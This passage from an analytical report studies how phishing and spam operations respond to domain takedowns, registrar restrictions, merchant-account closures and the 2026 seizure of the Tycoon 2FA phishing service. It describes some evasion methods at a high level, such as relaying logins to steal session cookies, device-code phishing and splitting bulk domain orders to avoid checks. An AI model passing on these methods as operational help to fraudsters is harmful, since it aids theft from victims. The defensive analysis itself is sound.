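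The assumption that a phisher runs one site at a time is more doubtful. A phisher who can launch a new site immediately has no reason to wait for the old one to go down, since the old one costs little to keep running and still catches 8 people a day. If new sites appear on a fixed schedule, faster takedown again reduces each site's victims from 30 to 18. Takedown increases harm only if it prompts the phisher to send extra lures or to send lures sooner.

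The rock-phish data don't show this happening. The gang quickly replaced the machines it lost, but a new machine only kept existing domains working and needed no new lures. The gang bought domains largely regardless of how many it had lost. Suspending a domain therefore probably prevented some harm, while cleaning up one machine achieved little as long as others could take over.

The gang's scarcest resource may have been the domains for its DNS servers, because every phishing site depended on them. Moore and Clayton saw no systematic effort to suspend these domains. They expected the gang to respond to such an effort by using numerical addresses for the servers, which would have made the gang slightly less flexible.

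### When a site no longer pays for itself

Replacement also has to be worth the money. A phisher makes a profit on a site only if:

value per victim × V(L) > cost of a site

Moore and Clayton's $572 is the victim's loss, and the phisher may get much less after selling the details or paying mules. The following table assumes the phisher earns $50 per victim, an invented figure. It also assumes that 18 victims arrive evenly over the first day after the report and 8 on each later day. The cost covers everything the phisher must pay for again, including the lures.

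| Cost of a replacement site | Victims needed | Break-even uptime |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.2 | 16 minutes |
| $100 | 2 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| $500 | 10 | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| $1,200 | 24 | 42 hours |

*Empirically Characterizing Domain Abuse and the Revenue Impact of Blacklisting* (Chachra, McCoy and colleagues, 2014) puts the price of a domain at between 10 cents and $10. If the domain were the only cost, defenders would have to remove the average site within 16 minutes of the report to make it unprofitable, about half the 33-minute median that Netcraft advertises. Making sites more expensive would give defenders more time. If a replacement cost $100, an uptime of 33 minutes would be short enough to make the average site unprofitable.

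Reducing the value of stolen details has a similar effect. If each victim's details are worth $25 instead of $50, a $100 site must stay up twice as long to break even, for 5 hours 20 minutes. Moore and Clayton thought banks were already having some success with controls that stop thieves from moving money out of accounts.

All of these times depend on the number of victims per site, which is very uncertain. The kits in Han and colleagues' honeypot that had any potential victims averaged 1.7 form submissions each. At $50 per submission, the average kit would earn $85 and never cover a cost of $100. The condition applies to a phisher's sites as a group. A few sites attract most of the victims, so one successful site can pay for many that go offline before earning anything.

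### Drug spammers who kept earning after a listing

Estimates of phishers' income are mostly guesses, but researchers have had access to real sales records from other kinds of online crime. Chachra and colleagues used a leaked database from SpamIt, a program that paid spammers a commission for sales of counterfeit drugs. For about 40,000 domains, they compared the time of each sale with the time URIBL, a blocklist used by email filters, listed the domain.

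| Domains | Revenue per domain |
|---|---|
| Listed (88%), before the listing | $21 |
| Listed (88%), after the listing | $147 |
| Never listed (12%) | $1,900 |

The results fit the profit condition. URIBL listed most of the domains within 48 hours, but by then the average one had brought in $21, more than twice the highest price of a new domain. Even if sales had stopped once a domain was listed, replacing it could still have been worthwhile. If the $21 came in evenly over 48 hours, a $10 domain would break even in about 23 hours and a 10-cent domain in about 14 minutes. The true times would be longer because the spammer received only part of each sale and had to pay to send the spam.

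In other respects the results contradict the model, which assumes that a site earns nothing after defenders act. Listed domains made 87% of their revenue after the listing. URIBL helped filters move messages to the junk folder, but it didn't stop anyone from visiting the shop, and some customers wanted the drugs enough to look for the emails there. Purchases from junk folders made up 20% of sales through Hotmail and 40% through Yahoo. Few people are likely to search their junk folder for a fake message from a bank, so the same filtering should work better against phishing.

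The model also treats all sites as equally easy to find. The domains that URIBL never listed earned 62% of the revenue, so even an instant block on all the others would not have affected most of the income. With the existing penalty, faster listing could have affected only the money earned before the listing, which was about $740,000, or roughly 5% of all revenue based on the figures per domain.

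The unlisted domains were missed mainly because their spam rarely reached the addresses that security companies set up as traps. Of the listed domains, 96% appeared in spam collected by such traps, compared with 0.5% of the unlisted ones. Finding more domains would therefore have helped URIBL more than listing the same ones sooner.

Spammers still replaced blocklisted domains, though the old ones continued to earn money. *Understanding URL Abuse for Profit*, a dissertation that analyses the sales and blocklist data, concludes that blocklisting limited the revenue from individual addresses but not the overall profitability of the business. It attributes the continued profitability to the low price of new domains, strong demand for the drugs, and spammers' skill at avoiding detection.

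### Counterfeit shops that moved to new domains

*Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) measured how long sellers of counterfeit luxury goods took to replace seized domains. For eight months from November 2013, the researchers ran daily Google searches for terms such as "cheap louis vuitton". Many results were "doorways", mostly hacked sites that sent visitors on to a shop selling counterfeits. Brands got courts to seize the shops' domains, and the researchers recorded which shops lost their domains and whether the doorways later led to new ones.

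The researchers also placed test orders and stopped before paying. Each shop numbered its orders in sequence, so the difference between two order numbers gave an upper limit on how many orders customers had placed in between.

Two firms, Greer, Burns & Crain (GBC) and SMGPA, carried out the seizures for the brands.

| | GBC | SMGPA |
|---|---|---|
| Shops seized | 214 | 76 |
| Average life before seizure | 58–68 days | 48–56 days |
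| Redirected to a new shop | 130 (61%) | 57 (75%) |
| Average time to redirect | Within 7 days | Within 15 days |
| New shops also seized | 59 | 22 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that such quick replacement makes seizures unlikely to undermine the business. By the replacement model's estimate, though, late seizure helped the sellers more than quick replacement did. If a shop sells at a steady rate, lasts L days and takes r days to replace, the seller keeps L ÷ (L + r) of normal sales. A seller whose shop lasts 63 days and takes 7 to replace keeps 90%, and one whose shop lasts 52 days and takes 15 to replace keeps 78%. If the brands had seized both shops after a week, the shares would have fallen to 50% and 32%.

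The calculation covers only shops that moved. The other 103 may have closed or moved unnoticed. Replacement times could also be shorter than measured, because a campaign could redirect its doorways before the researchers' crawler detected that the first domain was gone.

The brands also seized only 290 of the 7,484 shops in the study (3.9%), and each campaign usually ran several shops. After one campaign lost its British Abercrombie shop in February 2014, orders at three of its other shops continued as before. A seizure could cost 50 to 100 times as much as a new domain, and the brands usually spread the legal costs by seizing hundreds or thousands of domains in one batch, often with months between batches.

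The Abercrombie case doesn't fit the model well. The rate of new orders fell immediately after the seizure, though not to zero. Under the model, sales should have recovered almost completely, because the campaign pointed its doorways to a new domain within 24 hours. This is only one shop, but it suggests that a campaign can replace a domain faster than it can restore sales.

Another shop, which sold fake Chanel, avoided downtime by moving to a second domain at the end of June 2014. When its first domain was seized on July 11, the doorways were already sending customers to the new one. In the model, replacement begins after a takedown, but a seller who expects a seizure can move first. Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that the shop moved for this reason.

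In both cases the doorways survived. They brought in customers, as lures do for a phishing site, so a new shop didn't have to rank in Google's results itself. Brands could also have seized the doorways, but there were about 27,000 of them, and seizing an innocent owner's hacked site could have made a brand legally liable.

The largest drop in business that Wang and colleagues describe followed a loss of search traffic. In December 2013, most results for a campaign they call KEY disappeared from Google's top 100, and Google labelled about half of the rest as hacked. Orders fell soon afterwards, and the campaign's shops stopped processing purchases. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google had pushed the results down or the campaign had stopped promoting them. If Google was responsible, reducing the number of customers who reached the shops did more damage than seizing domains that the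 sellers could cheaply replace.

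## Where phishers go when registration or payment gets harder

Defenders can also act before a phisher has a replacement site, by making the next domain more expensive or checking who is buying it. The phisher may then give up, pay more or buy from someone else. Criminologists call the last response displacement. They have studied it mostly in street crime, where a police operation on one corner achieves little if the dealers move to the next.

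### Measuring displacement

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced a measure called the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It compares crime in a target area A, where the police intervene, a buffer B, where offenders would probably go instead, and a control C, which the intervention shouldn't affect. With 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after, the formula in Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* is:

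WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Suppose burglaries in A fall from 100 to 60, while C stays at 1,000. A/C then falls by 0.04. The buffer had 200 burglaries before, and the result depends on how many it has afterwards:

| Burglaries in B afterwards | Change in B/C | WDQ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | +0.06 | −1.5 | The buffer gained more crime than the target lost |
| 240 | +0.04 | −1 | Complete displacement |
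| 220 | +0.02 | −0.5 | Half the gain moved to the buffer |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | No displacement |
| 190 | −0.01 | +0.25 | The buffer benefited too |

The control area, C, matters because crime may be rising everywhere. If burglaries in C had risen from 1,000 to 1,200, a rise from 200 to 240 in the buffer would have been proportional, and the WDQ would be 0 instead of −1. The quotient is also meaningless unless crime in A fell relative to C, since otherwise there is no reduction for displacement to offset.

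The Center advises choosing areas that are close or logically connected, similar in scale, and free of contamination from the intervention. For burglary, the buffer can be the surrounding streets. Online, every seller is equally close, so a phisher who can't get a .cn name can choose from about 1,600 other domain endings, open a free hosting account or break into someone's website. A buffer that includes all these options leaves nothing to use as a control, while a narrow one misses most of the moves.

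Complete displacement seems to be rare in the crimes researchers have studied. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, summarizes a review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations, which tested for displacement 572 times. Displacement appeared in 26% of the tests, and benefits spread beyond the target in 27%. In 13 studies with enough data to compare the amounts, less crime moved to nearby areas on average than was prevented. An earlier review by Eck found substantial displacement in only 3 of 33 studies.

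There are good reasons to expect more displacement in phishing. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, offenders are more likely to move if they are career criminals after money, if they already know how to exploit the alternative, and if it is close by. A phisher who can use the same kit with a domain from a different registrar meets all three conditions. The Center also warns that the reviews may undercount displacement, partly because some offenders switch to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

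### From .cn to .ru

China's .cn registry provided an early test. For much of 2007 and 2008, it sold domain names for one yuan (about 10 to 15 US cents) with few checks on buyers, and spammers bought them in large numbers. On December 14, 2009, it began to require paper documents and to validate each applicant. The lowest price also rose, to 69 yuan (about $10).

Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, followed the domains that appeared in three collections of spam from November 2009 to March 2010, and looked up the registration dates of a random sample of 1,000. New .cn registrations by spammers nearly disappeared within days. By mid-January spammers were registering .ru names as fast as they had once registered .cn names, while registrations under .com, .net and .org stayed steady. With .ru as the buffer and the other three as the control,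 the WDQ would be close to −1. Total spam volume didn't change.

The spammers had also built up a stock of .cn domains, and the registry left existing domains alone. They kept using .cn domains in their messages for six weeks after the change, then switched to .ru within a single week in late January. Much of the fall in registrations came before the registry announced the new rules, and Liu and colleagues suspect that some spammers had inside information.

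The study covers spam in general, not phishing, and because the price and the paperwork changed together, it can't show which one drove the spammers out. A rule change in Russia soon afterward was a partial test of paperwork alone. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that from April 1, 2010, applicants for .ru names would have to supply a copy of a passport or company registration, and that spammers would probably move on again. But eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* reported that in August, apparently of the same year, .ru names still made up a third of the domains that the security company M86 saw in spam. Some of those names may have been stockpiled before the rule changed, as the .cn names had been.

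The Chinese registry lost a lot of business because of its strict rules. CENTR's *Evolution of .CN Registrations* records that .cn shrank to fewer than four million names, though it says most of the lost names were illicit. The registry later let individuals register with a personal identity document. Even the local benefit didn't last. In the year to April 2023, phishers used 117,785 .cn domains, more than under any other ending except .com, according to Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2023*.

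Liu and colleagues also studied a more selective measure, the large registrar eNom's agreement in September 2010 to act on reports from LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies. Of 1,223 spam-advertised pharmacy domains registered through eNom, 825 (67%) were eventually suspended. Owners transferred another 151 to other registrars. Of these, 100 domains, all belonging to the same sales program, moved to one registrar in three days.

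Unlike the .cn rules, eNom's suspensions disabled domains that spammers already owned. But eNom had only 9% of the pharmacy domains in the study, and most of the suspensions came on December 22, three months after the agreement. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that found spammers used a domain for less than six days on average. They conclude that a higher minimum price worldwide would probably slow spammers down, but that a higher price at one registry would have little effect.

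### The end of free domains

Freenom, a Dutch company, ran the country-code domains of Tokelau (.tk), Mali (.ml), Gabon (.ga), the Central African Republic (.cf) and Equatorial Guinea (.gq). It gave domain names away and made money by putting advertisements on expired ones. Meta sued it in December 2022 over names that imitated Facebook and other Meta brands. An Amsterdam court appointed a supervisory director after an investor complained about how the company was run. In January 2023 Freenom stopped accepting registrations.

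Interisle gives these counts for all phishing, except that the last row combines two figures from Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Trends May July 2023* with a calculation:

| Quarter | Attacks | Phishing domains | Attacks per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2022 | 404,914 | 248,414 | 1.6 |
| August–October 2022 | 568,856 | 296,540 | 1.9 |
| November 2022–January 2023 | 564,592 | 426,364 | 1.3 |
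| February–April 2023 | 382,422 | 208,031 | 1.8 |
| May–July 2023 | 462,293 | about 177,000 | 2.6 |

In the first full quarter without new Freenom domains, phishing attacks fell by 32% and phishing domains by 51%. Interisle thinks Freenom may account for much of the decline, but Freenom can't account for the whole drop in domains. Its domain endings supplied about 14% of the year's 1.12 million phishing domains, or roughly 157,000, while the quarterly count fell by 218,000. Even if phishers had used all 157,000 in the quarter before the fall, the other 60,000 or so of the drop must have come from other domains. The quarter before the fall was also unusually busy. Attacks in the quarter after it were only 6% lower than in May to July 2022.

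(A higher figure for Freenom, 60%, also circulates. That was its share of phishing domains under country-code endings in November 2022, not of all phishing domains.)

APWG's counts make the fall even less certain. APWG recorded 425,808 attacks in June 2026 and called this the highest monthly total since April 2023. It must therefore have counted at least that many in April 2023 alone, which is more than Interisle counted from February to April. Yet APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2023* describes the two organisations' overall trends as similar.

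Phishers replaced Freenom partly with subdomain providers, which are mostly free services that host a customer's page at an address such as customer.example.com. From May to July 2023, phishing attacks at these providers rose by 85%. Google's services hosted about 108,000 attacks and DuckDNS about 40,000, together almost a third of all phishing attacks. Total attacks fell again between August and October, to 368,377, but Interisle wrote that phishers seemed to have made up for the loss of Freenom by January 2024.

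Annual figures smooth out some of these swings:

| | Year to April 2023 | Year to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing attacks | 1,850,392 | 1,897,952 |
| Phishing domains | 1,124,679 | 1,117,670 |
| Share under country-code endings | 39% | 15% |
| Share under new generic endings, such as .top | 25% | 42% |
| Share under .com and .net | 31% | 37% |
| Attacks at subdomain providers | 302,086 | 454,948 |

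A rough WDQ is possible, with Freenom's endings as the target, the new generic endings as the buffer, and .com and .net as the control. Assuming that Freenom's share fell from 14% to zero:

WDQ = (42/37 − 25/31) ÷ (0 − 14/31) ≈ −0.73

By this measure, phishing that moved to the new generic endings offset about three quarters of the gain. But if the control is all the other country-code endings, whose share fell from about 25% to 15%, the WDQ is −3.2, which means phishers more than made up for their loss. Both controls are imperfect. Some of Freenom's users probably moved to .com, and phishing under .cn fell by half in the same year, possibly for reasons unrelated to Freenom. The buffer also leaves out subdomain providers, and the earlier year includes three months when Freenom was already closed to new customers.

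Total attacks rose by 3%, compared with 65% the year before. They might have risen faster without the closure, but Interisle says it can't tell why growth slowed, and lists police action and changes in reporting as other possible reasons.

Meta also sued the registrar Namecheap in 2020. They settled in April 2022, and new phishing domains there fell by more than half in the following quarter. Krebs on Security (2023) reports that neither this lawsuit nor the one against Freenom had much effect on total phishing. Dave Piscitello of Interisle told the site that phishers "flock" to whichever registrar has a promotion, use up a domain ending and move on. He compared the Freenom case to a boxer taking a count of eight, meaning that the interruption was temporary.

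### What has moved since 2024

Phishers kept changing domain endings after they replaced Freenom. In 2024, the five generic endings with the most phishing relative to their size were .lol, .bond, .support, .top and .sbs. Domain Name Wire's *Report names commonly used TLDs for phishing attacks* (2025) lists .xin, .bond, .help, .win and .cfd, so only .bond was on both lists. Toll scammers had adopted .xin, and nearly all .xin phishing domains came from one registrar owned by Alibaba. The share of phishing domains under .com and .net meanwhile fell from 37% to 32%, according to Coordination Center for TLD .RU's *Generic top-level domains most frequently used for phishing identified*.

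Attacks at subdomain providers moved in the opposite direction, falling by 55% in the year to April 2025, from 454,948 to 202,585. Strutt and Piscitello attribute most of the drop to less phishing on Google's Blogspot. Attacks elsewhere increased by about 318,000, so total attacks still rose by 3%. The number of phishing domains rose by 38%.

This looks like displacement from free pages to bought domains, but it could also reflect the end of one large campaign. A campaign imitating the Russian gas company Gazprom had used at least 44,461 Blogspot subdomains by April 2024. If its operators stopped, Blogspot's figures would have fallen even if no phishers had switched to bought domains.

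In the following year, attacks at subdomain providers more than doubled, to 432,990, mostly through providers other than Google. All other phishing grew just as fast, so subdomain providers' share of attacks stayed at about 10%, well below their 24% in the year to April 2024.

The latest counts are far higher than when Freenom closed. From May to July 2026, the Cybercrime Information Center recorded 1.13 million phishing domains, slightly more than Interisle found in the whole year to April 2024. Attacks rose by 41% from the previous quarter, but reports rose by 43%, so phishers may not have become more active. APWG measured an increase of only 10.1% for April to June. None of these sources isolates the effect of a new restriction, but they leave little doubt that phishers can still get as many domains as they need.

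### What abused registrars have in common

Changes like those at Freenom are rare, so for the ICANN-funded INFERMAL project, Nosyk and colleagues compared many registrars over a single period. They identified 14,474 domains that phishers registered and used between August 2023 and January 2024. For each combination of registrar and domain ending, such as Namecheap and .com, they recorded prices, payment methods, identity checks and other features. They used a regression to estimate how the number of phishing domains varied with each feature, holding the others constant.

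| Feature | Difference in phishing domains |
|---|---|
| Software can place orders or open accounts | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Each dollar of discount | +49% |
| Registrar accepts cryptocurrency | +30% |
| Each dollar off the normal price | +6.6% |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% |
| Email or phone check before purchase | −70% |
| Registrar accepts bank transfers | −74% |
| Free security certificate | −81% |

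The study's abstract gives the 49% figure for any reduction in fees, but in the results the figure applies only to discounts. The association with the normal price is much weaker.

Phishing domains cost $4.71 on average, compared with $8.62 for legitimate ones, according to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025). Registrars often limit a discount to one domain per customer, but phishers can get around the limit if their software can open a new account for each purchase. Four of the 31 registrars allowed automated account creation.

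The researchers also tested the registrars by trying to add names such as "facebook-login-page" to a shopping cart. Only two registrars refused. Another showed an automatic sales pitch recommending the name for a "secure and official login page for Facebook users".

But these percentages can't be used to predict what would happen if a registrar changed its policy. There is no obvious reason a free certificate would deter phishers, so the registrars that include one probably differ in some other way. Only 235 of the 14,474 domains came with a free certificate and 254 with free hosting, so both estimates are based on very little data.

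None of the 14 features in the model measures how many domains a registrar sells. A popular registrar will have more phishing domains than a small one even if phishers don't prefer it, and popular registrars may also be more likely to let software place orders. That could account for part of the 401% figure. ICANN notes more generally that the figure is a correlation, not evidence of cause.

A second model avoids some of this problem by comparing phishing domains with a sample of about 15,400 legitimate ones to estimate which features distinguish phishers from other customers. Its estimated effects are far smaller. A $10 discount raises the odds that a domain is malicious by about 14%, whereas the first model, taken literally, would predict 55 times as many phishing domains for the same discount. Restrictions on who may register lower the odds by 19%, and the normal price and payment methods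 make no clear difference.

Neither model showed that phishers avoid registrars that suspend domains quickly. That would make sense if phishers earn most of their money in the first hours, but the sample can't show whether they care about suspension speed. It covers only domains suspended within a month, so it omits registrars that never suspend domains, which phishers who cared about uptime would choose.

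Country-code endings give similar evidence on identity checks. In the European Union, Interisle found 5.2 maliciously registered phishing domains per 10,000 under endings with no requirements, 1.5 where the registry checks identity, and 0.9 where the buyer must live or do business locally. In Asia and the Pacific, the rate was higher under endings with checks (21.8) than under those with no requirements (18.8). Interisle finds a lower rate with checks there only when it leaves out .cn, which has checks and a great deal of phishing. Denmark's .dk registry also checks identity, but .dk has little abuse, and ICANN suggests that the difference is in how well each registry carries out its checks.

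Even a perfect estimate of these effects wouldn't show how much phishing a restriction prevents, because a registrar that introduces checks may lose 63% of its phishing domains to its competitors. If every registrar introduced checks, phishers would have fewer places to go, but Nosyk and colleagues expect some would use stolen identities or break into legitimate websites instead.

### Checks on bulk and linked registrations

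Several proposals would focus the checks on customers who buy many domains. Phishers registered at least 27% of phishing domains in bulk in the year to April 2024. Interisle recommends that registrars verify customers' identities before letting them buy in bulk, and that subdomain providers limit how many accounts and subdomains one customer can open. ICANN's summary of INFERMAL supports letting only vetted customers place orders by software. GoDaddy has already restricted part of its ordering system to customers with at least 50 domains.

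Checking only these customers would spare most legitimate ones. Rose and Aaron (2026) say in a letter to ICANN's board, *Submission of Interisle research report*, that security providers have already blocklisted 10% of domains registered under generic endings in 2025. They expect the share to grow, but an identity check on every buyer would still mainly affect legitimate buyers.

Phishers could respond by splitting their orders. Nosyk and colleagues cite research on spam in which 80% of domains were registered in groups, but only 10% in batches of more than 200. A threshold of 200 would therefore miss most of these domains. Nosyk and colleagues also cite a warning that phishers can avoid detection by spreading purchases over several days.

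The ICANN proposal described earlier would require a registrar with solid evidence against one domain to investigate the customer's others. This could eliminate a phisher's stock of domains, as the eNom suspensions did. If the .cn rules had also taken away spammers' unused domains in 2009, spammers would have had to find replacements immediately instead of six weeks later.

It is hard to tell which domains belong to the same phisher. In a study that Nosyk and colleagues describe, researchers started from a few known malicious domains and inferred which others the same people had registered. Of those, 73% later appeared on blocklists. Some of the rest may have been malicious domains that nobody caught, but a registrar that automatically suspended every inferred domain could have harmed innocent customers. Each registrar also sees only its own accounts, so a phisher who buys from five registrars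 would lose only the domains at the one that investigates.

### Closing merchant accounts

Spammers who sell goods need a bank that will process their customers' card payments, and such banks are much scarcer than domains. Levchenko and colleagues bought drugs, fake luxury goods and software from shops advertised in spam and traced the payments (*Click Trajectories*, 2011). Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

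A seller can replace a domain in minutes, but getting a new merchant account can take days or weeks. The seller must find a bank that accepts high-risk business and then satisfy the bank, the payment processor and the card network. Banks often hold back part of a risky seller's income to cover refunds, and the seller may lose that money if the bank closes the account.

*Priceless* (McCoy and colleagues, 2012) followed the sellers' banking arrangements for two years. During this period, brand owners made test purchases to find out which bank served a shop, then complained to Visa and Mastercard. The card networks can fine a bank for its merchants' violations, so the bank had a strong reason to close the account. These closures seriously disrupted the trade in counterfeit drugs and software. Sellers tried to adapt by finding other banks and by screening customers to keep out test buyers, but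 both took time and lost them sales.

Closing an account also affects every domain that uses it, including those that defenders haven't found. In the SpamIt case, the domains that the blocklist missed earned most of the revenue.

Most phishing has no such bottleneck, because the victim doesn't knowingly buy anything and the phisher doesn't need a merchant account. The phisher can sell the stolen details or move the money through mules. Mules are a weak point, but their accounts are spread across many banks, and closing one leaves the others open.

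Phishers' own payments for domains are no easier to block. Of the phishing domains in INFERMAL, 99.7% were registered through registrars that accepted credit cards, 98.9% through registrars that accepted PayPal, and more than two thirds through registrars that accepted Bitcoin. If registrars stopped taking cryptocurrency, phishers could still use stolen cards, and Interisle notes that purchases of cheap domains can stay below the amounts that trigger fraud checks.

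Fake shops are an exception if they charge customers' cards instead of only collecting the numbers, because they then need a merchant account, as counterfeit sellers do. A test purchase can reveal the bank that holds it. Closing these accounts could be especially useful because browsers don't detect most fake shops.

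## What happens after a phishing service is shut down

Many phishers rent from the same few phishing services, although most don't depend on a single bank the way counterfeit sellers do. Closing one of these services interrupts all its customers at once, including those whose sites nobody has found.

Tycoon 2FA, which appeared in August 2023, was one of the largest phishing services. According to Microsoft, prices started at $120 for ten days or $350 for a month. Customers got a control panel with fake login pages for Microsoft 365, Gmail and other services, along with hosting, redirecting links and protection against security scanners. To get past two-factor login, the pages relayed each login to the real service and stole the session cookie, the token that keeps a user logged in.

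Taking down one Tycoon site achieved little, because the service created subdomains automatically and often dropped them within 24 to 72 hours anyway. Rebuilding the service should take much longer than replacing a site, and in the replacement model, longer replacement times mean less harm. But customers can move to a competitor. Tycoon didn't send emails for them, so they still had their mailing lists and sending tools when it went down.

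Microsoft (2026) links Tycoon to an estimated 96,000 victims since 2023. It also says the service accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked in mid-2025, including more than 30 million emails in a single month. The 62% must refer to a narrower category than all phishing email, because 30 million is only about 1% of the 2.9 billion phishing emails Microsoft detected in January 2026.

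### Three measurements of the same seizure

On March 4, 2026, Europol announced that police in six countries, working with Microsoft and other companies, had seized 330 domains that Tycoon used for its control panel and phishing pages. Three companies have published figures on what happened next. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* draws on incidents at organisations whose security CrowdStrike manages. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) covers organisations that use Okta's software to log in to Microsoft accounts. Microsoft counted phishing emails that led to Tycoon.

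| Source | Before the seizure | After the seizure |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, Tycoon activity | Early 2026 level | 25% of the earlier level on March 4 and 5, then back to it |
| Okta, phishing attempts | 885 in the month before | 1,470 through the end of March, 631 in April |
| Microsoft, emails | 8.9 million in February | Down 15% in March, 22% in April, 74% in May and 20% in June |

The three sources conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. All three show that Tycoon was still working in March, when CrowdStrike's figures end. Okta and Microsoft both recorded a fall in April, the last month of Okta's figures. Microsoft's steepest drop came in May, which neither of the other sources covers.

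The companies also measure different things. The phishing service's customers can keep sending emails after the phishing page has gone, so Microsoft's email count may understate the immediate disruption. Microsoft says far fewer targets could reach a working page after the seizure, but CrowdStrike saw no material decline in the number of accounts that phishers broke into, which is closer to a measure of harm. Differences between the two companies' customers may explain the discrepancy. CrowdStrike handled at least 30 suspected Tycoon incidents from March 4 to 6, and a few successful phishers could strongly affect a sample of that size. Okta's numbers are also small enough that one or two campaigns could account for the rise in March.

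Microsoft's monthly total for March understates the drop in emails, because almost a third of them came in three days early in the month. If the rest were spread evenly over the remaining days, the daily rate would be about 40% below February's. But Tycoon could still support large campaigns. On March 17, someone sent more than 1.5 million messages to over 179,000 organisations, and most of the phishing pages that Microsoft traced from them were Tycoon's.

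Tycoon recovered quickly partly because the seizure missed some of its infrastructure. CrowdStrike lists ten domains that hosted Tycoon pages in March, and every one with a known registration date was registered before the seizure. It also lists server addresses from which Tycoon logged in to stolen accounts. CrowdStrike suggests the operators acquired most of these after the seizure, but its own table shows that five were first seen on March 1 or 2, before the seizure. Tycoon also found some new suppliers. Okta had traced most of the earlier activity to three networks, and within two days of the seizure the service was appearing on new ones. Only one of the original three continued to host it.

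Microsoft took part in the operation and has an interest in showing that it worked. CrowdStrike and Okta sell protection against this kind of attack, so they benefit if customers think the threat persists.

### How much Tycoon had declined already

Microsoft describes June's volume as a 92% decline since the operation began, but it compares June with the monthly average for the second half of 2025, which was 15.1 million emails. Chaining the monthly changes from February, the last full month before the seizure, gives a smaller fall:

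0.85 × 0.78 × 0.26 × 0.80 ≈ 0.14

Monthly volume in June was about 86% below February's. It fell by 13.9 million between late 2025 and June, and 6.2 million of that drop (45%) came before the seizure. Microsoft suggests that the earlier decline came from a lull after the holidays and its own January action against RedVDS, a service that many Tycoon customers used to send emails. The decline wasn't steady, with volume falling by 54% in January and rising by 44% in February.

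Okta's figures show an even larger fall before police seized the domains. The company detected 11,199 attempts in July 2025, 5,982 in August and 885 in the month before March 4, which is also a fall of 92%.

Phishing that didn't use Tycoon offers a rough comparison. Many phishing pages sit behind a CAPTCHA, a test that is supposed to tell people from software, because it keeps security scanners out. Microsoft publishes the number of these attacks and Tycoon's share of them, from which the number using other services follows:

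| Month | Attacks behind a CAPTCHA | Tycoon's share | Attacks using other services |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 10.5 million | 76% | 2.5 million |
| March 2026 | 11.9 million | 41% | 7.0 million |
| April 2026 | 8.2 million | 16% | 6.9 million |
| May 2026 | 2.9 million | 18% | 2.4 million |
| June 2026 | 2.2 million | 12% | 1.9 million |

(The December and May totals come from the published monthly changes. Microsoft sometimes describes the share as a share of sites, so the last column is approximate.)

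In April, attacks through other services hardly changed while Tycoon's share collapsed, as expected if the seizure worked. But in May, attacks through other services fell by about two thirds, almost as steeply as Tycoon's total email volume, which fell 74%. The seizure can't easily explain the drop in other services. Perhaps a few large senders stopped or changed methods, or Microsoft's detection changed. Whatever the cause, it may also have contributed to Tycoon's drop.

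Tycoon then almost disappeared. The third-quarter edition of Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* reports about 21,000 Tycoon emails in July, 99.8% below February. Most of the remaining volume vanished between June and July, four months after the seizure. The operators may have given up, or they may have changed the kit so much that Microsoft no longer recognized it.

The seizure probably contributed to this decline, though its immediate effect was small. By late March, Tycoon was moving most of its domains away from Cloudflare, a web-services company that had taken part in the operation. Cloudflare's systems had made Tycoon's pages harder to scan and take down, and Tycoon was still looking for a replacement in June. Customers may have left gradually as their pages became less reliable. None of the published data test this explanation.

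### Where Tycoon's customers went

Some phishers were using several services before Tycoon declined. The emails in the March 17 campaign appeared to come from a single tool, but the campaign's pages belonged to Tycoon and two competitors, Kratos and EvilTokens. A phisher with accounts at three services can direct new lures to the other two when one closes.

Microsoft found no single service that replaced Tycoon at a similar scale by the end of June, but attackers may have moved to many small ones. Phishing behind CAPTCHAs began to rise again in the third quarter, when hardly any of it could have come from Tycoon.

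Microsoft says that Tycoon itself probably became popular because of action against two competitors, Caffeine and RaccoonO365. The timing doesn't fit RaccoonO365 well, because police and companies acted against it in September 2025, after Tycoon had peaked in Okta's data. Some of RaccoonO365's customers may have moved to Tycoon later. Microsoft's chart shows about 23 million Tycoon emails in November, roughly 50% more than the monthly average for that half-year, but Okta's counts kept falling.

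Okta also thinks several Tycoon users have taken up device-code phishing, which exploits a login method designed for televisions and other devices without a convenient keyboard. The phisher starts a login and receives a code, then persuades the victim to enter it on Microsoft's genuine website. Microsoft gives the phisher's device access to the account. Because the victim logs in on the real site, there is no fake login form for a browser to block, and a passkey doesn't protect the victim.

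Recent device-code campaigns use the same kinds of CAPTCHAs, redirects and defences against scanners as Tycoon did, and the security company Proofpoint found a trace of a Tycoon address in a PDF from one of them. This evidence suggests that some of the same people are involved, but it doesn't show how many switched or whether they did so because of the seizure.

Phone calls through Microsoft Teams, the workplace chat program, have grown too. The callers usually pretend to be from the victim's technical support department. By the end of June, weekly attempts were almost ten times their mid-2025 level, but only about 80% above their level at the start of 2026. They must have grown more than fivefold before January, so most of the increase can't be a response to the March seizure.

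Total phishing volume can't show how much displacement there was. Microsoft detected 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter, 7.6 billion in the second and 7.3 billion in the third. September had almost 3 billion, 41% more than August. Tycoon's 8.9 million emails in February were about 0.3% of that month's total. Even if every Tycoon customer had quit phishing, the drop would be too small to see among these fluctuations.

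### Other services closed in 2026

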